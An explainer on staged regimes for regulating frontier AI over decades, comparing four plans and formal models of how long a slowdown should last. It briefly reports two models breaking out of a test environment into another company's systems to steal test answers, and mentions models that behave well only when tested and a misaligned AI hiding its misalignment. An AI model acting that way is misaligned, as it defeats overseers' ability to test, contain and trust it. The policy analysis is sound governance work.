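# Staged regulation of AI development over decades

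## What a staged regime for AI development is

A staged regime for AI development is a set of rules under which the most capable AI systems may become more capable only in planned stages. Each stage has its own limits and conditions for moving on, and the stages together could take ten years or longer. No country has such a regime. The idea has gained support since 2023, mostly among people who expect companies to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task) and who doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it.

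The main limit within a stage is the capability ceiling, the highest level of AI ability that anyone may build during that stage. The ceiling rises only when milestones are met, such as a test result, a safety finding or a working monitoring system. A gate separates each stage from the next, and there someone judges whether developers and governments have met the milestones. In most versions, a regulator sets the limits and decides at the gate. The parties also need verification, a way to check that the others keep the rules, especially when they are rival states with good reason to suspect each other.

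Suppose, for example, that the first stage forbids any system that can do AI research without human help. The regulator sets two milestones: inspectors can account for nearly all advanced chips in the member countries, and outside testers can reliably catch a model that behaves well only while being tested. If both are met after three years, the regulator allows more capable systems. If only the first is met, the limit stays in place until the second is too, however long that takes.

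That last feature distinguishes a staged regime from a permanent ban, which has no gates, and from a short pause, which ends on a set date rather than at a milestone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the moratorium calls of that period were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. The same paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, a condition much closer to a gate.

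A staged regime has to cover training and internal use, or its ceiling will apply only to the models that companies sell. Ordinary product rules apply when a company sells something, which works tolerably well for products like toasters that rarely do harm before they are sold. An unreleased AI model, however, can do harm from inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that applies only from the point of sale would not have covered it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) had already criticized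 early government rules on AI for often leaving out systems still in research and development.

### How AI systems gain capability

Developers make a model by training it, which means a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well on huge quantities of examples and tasks. They usually measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Larger runs generally produce more capable models, and better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

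Bengio and colleagues roughly estimated how fast AI development was moving when they wrote. Each year, spending on training the leading models tripled, chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective, and algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient. These gains multiply, so spending and chips together gave about 4.2 times the previous year's computation (3 × 1.4), and better algorithms made that equivalent to about 10.5 times (4.2 × 2.5).

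By the same arithmetic, a limit on computation alone would become less effective over time. If a regulator froze the size of training runs but algorithms kept improving 2.5-fold a year, after four years a run of the permitted size would be equivalent to about 39 of the original ones. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and a tight limit would slow them too. But a fixed compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies) still allows more capable systems each year unless the regulator lowers it or also limits research on algorithms.

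Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, speeds up everything else. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The fear is that automated research will build on its own results and cause a rapid rise in capability, called an intelligence explosion.

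A regulator can control each of these at a different point. Training runs need large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count. Algorithms are ideas, which spread through papers, code and people who change jobs. For automated research, the regulator can restrict which models a company uses on its own research, or how many chips it gives to that work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out several such rules that could be used separately. One would make companies use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers, which leaves less for building new models. Another would make a company wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research.

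They call the general aim pacing, which they define as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. A staged regime is one way to pace development. Another is a rule like the nine-month delay, which would slow development without milestones or gates.

### From a yearly limit to "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI, a company that such a regime would bind, published one of the earliest sketches, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, or that major governments could set up a joint project and fold the existing efforts into it. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Above some threshold of capability or computing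 power, the new agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits.

This proposal has much of a staged regime: a regulator, a threshold, and verification by tracking computing power and energy use. But it has no milestones, so capability rises at a set yearly rate regardless of what safety researchers have learned.

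The three founders also explained why they would not simply stop. They thought the benefits were too large. They also argued that because superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year and the number of builders was growing, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This is a serious argument, and it also applies to holding a low ceiling for a decade, since the same falling costs and growing number of builders would make the ceiling harder to enforce. Supporters of stages can reply that people have less reason to cheat if the ceiling will eventually rise. That seems right, but a staged regime would still need monitoring.

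Bengio and colleagues, whose paper circulated in 2023 before *Science* published it, introduced the conditions. They wanted policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements if AI advances quickly and looser ones if it slows. (Their milestones are capability levels that trigger rules, whereas a milestone in a staged regime is a condition for letting capability rise.) They also wanted developers to bear the burden of proof by presenting a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, they argued, since a model that fails a task today may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Good test results alone are therefore not enough to justify letting capability rise. They thought the approach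 could also win over sceptics, because a developer whose system is limited will find it easy to show that it is safe.

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups proposed plans of this kind that included dates. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full text with 1,224 signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*; Willison (2026) later gave the count as 1,324. The signers wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capability might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country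 wants to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." for pacing automated AI development, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Prominent signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes an early tally of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI, and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, about 4% of the staff counted there. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too soft and asked what good "security measures" and "oversight" would do once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest.

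The letter contains no ceiling, stages or regulator, so it is weak evidence that the industry would accept a staged regime. It is much stronger evidence that the tools for such a regime do not exist, because its signatories are well placed to know.

### Halt, go slowly, or carry on

Three positions recur in this debate, and a staged regime sits in the middle of them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI work on demand, and then use it. The halt would last until the field had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which the team thinks might take decades of research. A public statement of October 2025 similarly called for no superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific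 consensus that it can be safe. The MIRI team acknowledges that its own plan is difficult to implement, slow to deliver AI's benefits and "not a complete strategy".

A halt of this sort would last until its conditions are met, which may take a generation, but it is not a permanent ban. Its supporters and those who prefer stages disagree mostly about whether building somewhat stronger systems under supervision teaches people enough about safety to justify the danger. Amodei thinks it does, arguing that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. The MIRI team replies, in effect, that developers have little understanding of how their systems work and no robust way to steer them, and that a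 mistake with a strong enough system may leave no chance to try again.

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of advancing slowly under supervision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. He calls for legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In July 2026, Altman told reporters he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development, Axios reported. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, open to third-party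 checks, because AI was likely to move faster than governments could.

People in this camp disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate that deal, and resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as the competition allows. Only the longer estimate calls for an institution that lasts for decades, because a handful of rules on a few American companies might be enough for a slowdown of a year or two.

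The Trump administration holds that the United States should not slow down. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and leaves the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to "stifle" the technology. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as the companies taking responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

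There are serious arguments against slowing AI development. According to Axios, companies whose value is tied to AI make up roughly 40% of the US stock market, and American companies and policymakers fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. If AI speeds up medical progress, delay would also mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before its cure, acknowledges this while arguing for delay. The argument about China is strong against a slowdown by the US alone, but much weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, provided each can verify that the other is complying.

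Nolan reported that the administration restricted several new models in the two months before the July letter: Anthropic suspended two for some weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

### The situation in December 2026

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. These laws require frontier developers (companies or state projects that build the most capable systems of their time) to disclose certain information to the public and the authorities, but they don't limit what developers may build.

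Congress is considering three serious bills and has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one, the MONITOR Act, as a licensing scheme that would put into law the administration's current practice of approving models before release. It would control which models are released but would not limit what a company builds and uses internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is close to what OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders to halt would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. No regulator anywhere currently sets a limit on AI capabilities.

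## The stages in the main proposals

Advocacy and research groups, not governments, have written the detailed designs for staged regimes. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, from the Future of Life Institute, and a draft treaty from MIRI followed in 2025. The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.

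All four proposals would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for years, and all four eventually depend on an international agreement. In three of them, the stages are mainly steps in imposing restrictions. Only Plan A goes into much detail about how a ceiling would rise. The proposals mostly don't set out a series of capability levels with a test at each one.

### Stopping first

MIRI's plan is the strictest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades. People often call it "Plan S", after the AI Futures Project's list of ways the US could respond to superintelligence. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the list. The US could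 make a deal with China (Plan A), sabotage rival projects to gain time (B), use up its lead (C), race (D) or join in shutting everything down (S).

During the halt, people could keep using existing AI. Developers could train small models freely, and medium-sized ones with approval, under inspection and using only approved methods. Nobody could train anything larger. The treaty would also stop research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. In practice, new models would mostly have to stay below roughly the level of the best AI that existed when the halt began.

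Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because they want to stop development before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Once such a system exists, a regulator has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which takes much more intrusive inspection. This reasoning made sense in 2025 but may already be out of date, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude now writes. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules for running models from the start.

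The treaty's stages lead up to the full agreement. Governments would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and take more demanding steps later. Scher and colleagues note that arms control has historically grown in this way, and that it lets governments do something before they are ready for a halt. But the steps have no real milestones, because each one depends on political will. Nobody can certify that the world's leaders are worried enough to take the next step, in the way an inspector can check whether a country has accounted for its chips.

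Once the treaty is in force, an Executive Council would govern it. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states could join. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. The council would be small so that few parties have to agree to change a rule.

For the way out, Scher and colleagues offer conditions that they describe as still open to debate:

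- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add more, such as an answer to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power.

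Some of these conditions would work better as milestones than others. Outsiders can examine a track record, and requiring several years of it stops anyone from declaring success after one good result. A consensus is much harder to determine, since someone has to decide whose agreement counts and how many dissenters are too many. The monitored project is an odd condition because it is presumably also what would follow the halt. Its inclusion suggests that development would resume as a single supervised project, rather than at each company separately.

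The halt could also end because it fails. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders who suspect that a covert project (AI development hidden from the other parties) is nearing superintelligence. These leaders would have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, and a list of safety conditions would not help them much with that decision.

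*A Narrow Path* also stops first, but it begins with national law. It has three phases, which ControlAI numbers from zero:

- **Phase 0, "Safety".** Countries immediately create the laws and institutions needed to prevent AI that people cannot control. If they do this well, nobody should be able to develop superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, "Stability".** International institutions keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or because of rogue developers.
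- **Phase 2, "Flourishing".** Scientists learn to measure intelligence properly and engineers learn to build AI that is safe by design, as foundations for what ControlAI calls "transformative AI under human control".

Each phase depends on the one before it, because careful science is of little use if a rival can ignore it and build superintelligence anyway. The milestone for Phase 2 is therefore a stable international system, not any behaviour of an AI model. However, ControlAI's outline gives no measure of stability, and a treaty organisation can look stable for years only because no member has yet had a strong reason to cheat. Phase 0 should hold off superintelligence for 20 years, but that period does not determine when Phase 2 begins or what happens once it ends.

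### A cap with tiers beneath it

Aguirre's essay uses the word "gate" differently. Its Gates are openings to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and Aguirre thinks humanity should close them. Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, generality means it can do many things that nobody trained it for, and intelligence means it matches human experts at what it does best.

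*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, separates what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. Prohibiting superintelligence requires a limit that inspectors can check, so Aguirre proposes a cap on the computation used to train and run any AI system. Very capable general systems below the cap vary too much for a single limit, so regulators need some judgement to manage them.

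The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* give an example of how the cap could come into force in four steps:

1. The US government asks companies that are based in the country, do business there or use its chips to stop any new training run above the cap. It urges other countries to do the same and warns them that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, the government requires companies to register large training runs, and requires chipmakers to build controls into their hardware.
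3. The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.
4. The agency and its members agree on limits, which become law in each member country. The agency also receives reports of computation directly from the chips.

America's pause in the first step is a conditional offer, and if China turned it down, the whole sequence could stop there. The MIRI draft has no such early stopping point, because its halt starts only after the main parties have agreed to it.

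Below the cap, the rules depend on how many of the three properties a system is strong in. A system that is weak in all three faces no requirements. If it is strong in one, as GPT-4 was in generality and the protein-folding program AlphaFold is in intelligence, developers can train it freely but may need a safety case to release it. If it is strong in two, they must register before training, and their safety case must pass independent audits. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve their safety and security plan before training, and before release they must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within authorised levels. They must also show that the system is controllable and has an off switch that nobody can remove. Training or running anything above the cap is illegal until countries agree to lift the cap.

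Aguirre's gate to AGI would be less firmly closed than the essay's title for it suggests, because a developer could build AGI below the cap if a national regulator approved. Aguirre expects liability law to be a major deterrent, especially early on, because liability rules take less time to set up than a new agency. Companies would owe damages for any harm an AGI caused, even if they had not been careless, and in the worst cases their executives could face criminal charges. Aguirre hopes companies would then hold off on AGI until they could make it trustworthy. Later, companies could avoid the harshest liability by following the regulator's rules.

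The tiers have also become outdated quickly. By Aguirre's definitions, the best current models probably count as strong in all three properties. Rules meant to stop anyone from building AGI without permission would now have to start by licensing products already on sale. A regulator could do that, but it would be regulating existing systems rather than deciding in advance whether they could be built.

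The agency could raise the cap, opening the way to superintelligence, if doing so was "safe and advisable", and Aguirre suggests provable guarantees of safety as the standard. No developer can offer such a proof for today's models, so the cap might stay in place for a very long time. It could also be lowered to offset better algorithms. Aguirre deliberately leaves the distant future open and sets out no stages between the cap and a global discussion of what to do next. People may choose to build AGI that they can really control, or even decide that machines would run the world better, but the essay asks that they first understand the science and hold that discussion.

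### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is both a story and a policy paper. It follows the world year by year while the American government makes good decisions and other countries behave as they plausibly would. It recommends the policies in the story and tries to predict their effects. The dates illustrate how things might go and are not deadlines. In its timeline, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did not intervene.

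**The deal, 2029.** The United States and China agree not to race. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while the governments negotiate the rules for starting again. Semafor described the plan as a call for a temporary pause on frontier research, which is accurate for this stage, but the pause lasts only about a year. The next stage needs equipment that lets each side see what the other's data centres are doing. Getting that equipment to work is probably the clearest milestone in any of the four plans, because it is a yes-or-no condition.

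**The rise, early 2030s.** Companies begin training again. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, at the same rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them, but they have to publish their research and use data centres that the governments monitor. Other countries can join as observers. They follow the rules in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth, although Alexander doubts that they get a real vote.

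Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, while everyone else could check what they were doing. He compares this to the way American and Soviet staff planned together during the Second World War, in constant contact but without trusting each other. The governments would keep working together in this way rather than only signing a treaty.

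**The hold, mid-2030s.** The ceiling on AI capability stops rising at about the level of the top human experts, but the number of AIs keeps doubling once or twice a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend" paid from economic growth. Countries agree to limit their economies to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for computing power. MIRI's treaty would ban training AI this capable.

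The AIs stay in heavily guarded data centres, where other AIs and people watch what they do. Their most important job is alignment research. Researchers first use AIs that they only partly trust to help make AIs that they can trust more. Those AIs then take on most of the problem. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years.

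**The handover** comes around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Governments give the AIs the final say over a few matters that could end in disaster, such as launching nuclear weapons, but human leaders still make policy. The condition for superintelligence is stricter, because an alignment method that works for AIs at the level of human experts might fail for something far more capable. In the scenario, superintelligence still arrives soon after the handover. Alexander attributes this timing to the needs of the story, and thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. Kokotajlo also says the hold can go on indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

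The sources differ slightly on how long the hold lasts. Alexander's post describes about ten years of work by expert-level AIs, but a hold from the mid-2030s to 2040 would last only about five. The ten years make sense if they are counted from the deal, with about five years to reach the level of top experts and five more at that level.

In the scenario, the international deal comes before any serious American rules. Since July, Lifland and colleagues have also come to think it may be better to start with the rules, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow down too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes what amounts to an extra stage at the front. From January 2027, American companies would have to move computing power away from making their models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence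 explosion by a year, and they think governments should use that year to put Plan A or Plan S in place. This stage is politically easier to start than an international deal because Congress could begin it without waiting for Beijing.

Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will be adopted at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if that happened, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Many people reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that it is hard to discuss, and sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and those who don't. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, accepts that someone who doesn't should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. This seems right, and it applies to all four roadmaps, because their burdens make little sense if the danger is decades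 away.

### The four plans compared

| Plan | End point | Length | Limits on | Who decides | What ends the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | The science and engineering for powerful AI under human control | 20 years without superintelligence; no dates for the later phases | AI that people cannot control, above all superintelligence | National governments, then international institutions | The outline gives no condition |
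| MIRI's draft treaty (Plan S) | Superintelligence only when it is safe to build | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Proven alignment methods, strong controls and a monitored project; or the treaty's collapse |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A later choice about whether to build AGI or superintelligence | No set length | Computation for training and running AI; below the cap, systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence | National regulators, then an international agency and its members | An agreement to raise the cap, perhaps after provable guarantees of safety |
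| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Aligned superintelligence | About ten years from the deal, or longer if alignment takes longer | Capability of new models, and growth in computing power | The United States and China together, each regulating its own companies | Very high confidence in alignment |

The most important disagreement is about where to stop. Plan A stops at AI as good as the best human experts so that those AIs can help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call this kind of plan an irresponsible gamble. They argue that AIs only just good enough to do the research may not solve the hardest problems quickly, while AIs that are clearly good enough are more dangerous. In either case, people would have to rely on the work of systems they don't yet know they can trust. Aguirre objects on more practical grounds to building a system first and judging its danger afterwards. Once a company has spent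 a fortune on a system, it is under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it.

The AI Futures Project reasonably replies that deals between rivals do not last. If the deal collapses in its third year, people will have had useful help from better AIs under Plan A, but will have gained little besides time under Plan S. The project says the choice depends on how stable the deal would be and whether scaling up early on makes AI safer or more dangerous. Someone who expects a stable deal and doubts that stronger AIs would help much with safety should prefer Plan S.

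The two plans are also closer than their names suggest. Plan A expresses sympathy for a version of Plan S that stops frontier AI from becoming more capable, gives the world several years to think, and then resumes. That halt would last at least three to five years, compared with about one in Plan A. The remaining differences are mostly the length of the first stage, how fast capabilities then rise, and how willing each side is to refuse further increases.

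Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen spelled out, but he still doubts it would work. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he explains that people working on alignment with AIs are likely to settle on wrong answers, and that the right course will probably be to back off, which they will be reluctant to hear. But he can imagine a careful and lucky world in which people heed the warning signs partway through Plan A and switch to Plan S. That switch would only work if someone had the power to block further development for years.

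### Gates without rules

MIRI's treaty and Aguirre's essay both limit computation, which inspectors can measure, as a proxy for capability. The proxy is crude, as Aguirre admits, but everyone can tell when a training run has exceeded the limit. Plan A limits capability itself, so it needs a test for whether a model has reached the ceiling, and "top human expert" is a hard level to test for because AI skills are very uneven. A model might prove theorems that no mathematician could, yet be poor at running a long project, and the two governments would have to decide whether it had reached the ceiling. They would face similar decisions each time they raised the ceiling. MIRI's rule is easier to administer because officials only have to refuse until there is a very strong case for doing otherwise.

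A gate also needs a rule for what happens when countries disagree. In Aguirre's plan the ban stands until countries agree to lift it, so a deadlock leaves the cap where it is. Plan A seems to work the same way for the ceiling, which the United States and China raise together, but it is looser about methods. Countries can see each other's research, and if they object to something, Plan A says "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it", so a deadlock lets the research go ahead. Suppose one country's regulator approves a training method that makes models subtly more capable in ways the standard tests miss. The other countries would have to notice, work out what had happened and persuade a government that benefits from the method to give it up. That would take time, during which other companies could copy the published method.

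Plan A considers what would happen if a regulator approved a flawed safety case. Its main concern is that a harmful AI design could get through all the safeguards. But the decision to hand over power in 2040 depends on people being very certain, and certainty can only serve as a milestone if someone specifies who must be certain and what could change their minds. By then, AIs will have done most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned AI might know that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. If so, the people making the decision could have a great deal of reassuring evidence, much of it produced by the systems they were trying to judge.

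## Deciding how many years the stages should take

Plan A would take about ten years and MIRI's halt perhaps several decades, although both are meant mainly to allow time for safety research. The two proposals are based on different guesses about how long rivals would keep to an agreement and how much researchers would learn in the meantime.

### Reasons for more time and for less

Researchers do not yet know how to align superintelligence, and more years give them more chances to find out. Governments also need time, since the equipment for monitoring data centres is one to two years away, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post for Plan A, Kokotajlo says a few decades might also bring better public debate, a shift in the burden of proof, and widespread monitoring that protects privacy, but could leave the world worse prepared.

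Alexander argues for finishing within a decade or two, partly because the agreement might not last longer. Arms-control deals have lasted anywhere from two years to a few decades, and if this one collapsed after fifty years of little progress, the race would start again. Inspectors would also miss a few chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, inspectors would have too many places to search, and neither country could be sure that the other was complying. Preventing computers from becoming that capable might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

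Delay also leads to deaths that a superintelligence could prevent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. That makes about 620 million in ten years, and a superintelligence that could cure most diseases would save many of them. It might also help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other dangers combined, and to raise it if the danger from AI is low. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the others would, but still decades, not centuries.

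### How long an agreement might last

If an agreement has a constant 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting 10 years, a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly risk is 2%, the chance of lasting 30 years is 55%, and if it is 10%, the chance is 4%. People who disagree by a few percentage points about the yearly risk will therefore disagree widely about whether a thirty-year plan would last.

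To find the best length, we also need to know how much each extra year reduces the risk. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk. If the agreement lasts for its planned T years, people build superintelligence carefully at the lower risk. If it collapses early, they race, and the risk returns to 50%. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, the overall risk is 0.5 × [1 − 0.95ᵀ × (1 − 0.9ᵀ)], which is about 31% for a ten-year plan, 34% for twenty years and 40% for thirty. A five-year plan also gives 34%, so being wrong by a few years matters little, but a thirty-year plan reduces the risk only about half as much as a ten-year plan.

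The best length, in years, changes with both rates:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Research removes 5% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| 5% | 14 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

A stable agreement justifies a longer plan. If research is fast, the plan should be shorter, because most of the benefit comes early and later years mainly add chances for the agreement to collapse. Slow research justifies a longer plan, but only up to a point. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it is never worth planning for more than about 20 years, however slow the research is.

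This example pessimistically assumes that a collapse wastes all the research. Published results would still exist, and if developers used them while racing, a longer plan would look better.

On the other hand, assuming a constant chance of collapse may be too optimistic. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower, in which each stays only while it would have time to respond to secret progress by the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheated could advance. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start, but only 5.7 months after two years. With less warning, each side has to monitor the other more closely, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of them. If both countries do matched safety research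 that the other can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. By comparison, Plan A's hold at the level of top experts would last about 60 months.

Gan assumes the national payoffs and calls the calibration illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date to plan around. But the mechanism seems sound: an agreement that lets computing power grow gets more fragile as it ages, so a country that wants a long pause has reason to limit new chips as well as new models.

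### Formal models of delay

The table above follows a rule that Bostrom attributes to a 2021 model by Binder, which is to wait until the proportional yearly gain in safety falls to the yearly risk of waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

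Economists have studied the related question of how fast to adopt a risky technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it does.

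In their model, society becomes more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. If people initially think there is a 50% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and that if it does it will arrive at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without one lower their estimate to about 27%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, in the least dangerous industries, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. When the possible damage is large, faster technical progress eventually makes slower adoption optimal, because the damage grows with capability and a short delay gives up only a small share of the long-run benefits.

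The result supports stages for using AI across the economy, not for building more capable AI. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people instead learn by using AI, the case generally shifts towards faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it. This is a good argument for letting people use today's models widely while a ceiling holds. It is a much worse argument for building superintelligence to see what happens, because people might not be able to undo that. Years without harm under a halt would not be very reassuring either, since nobody would have built the dangerous system.

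In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his model, consumption grows by 10% for each year the AI runs, and each year carries a fixed risk of extinction. Running the AI is worthwhile until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption.

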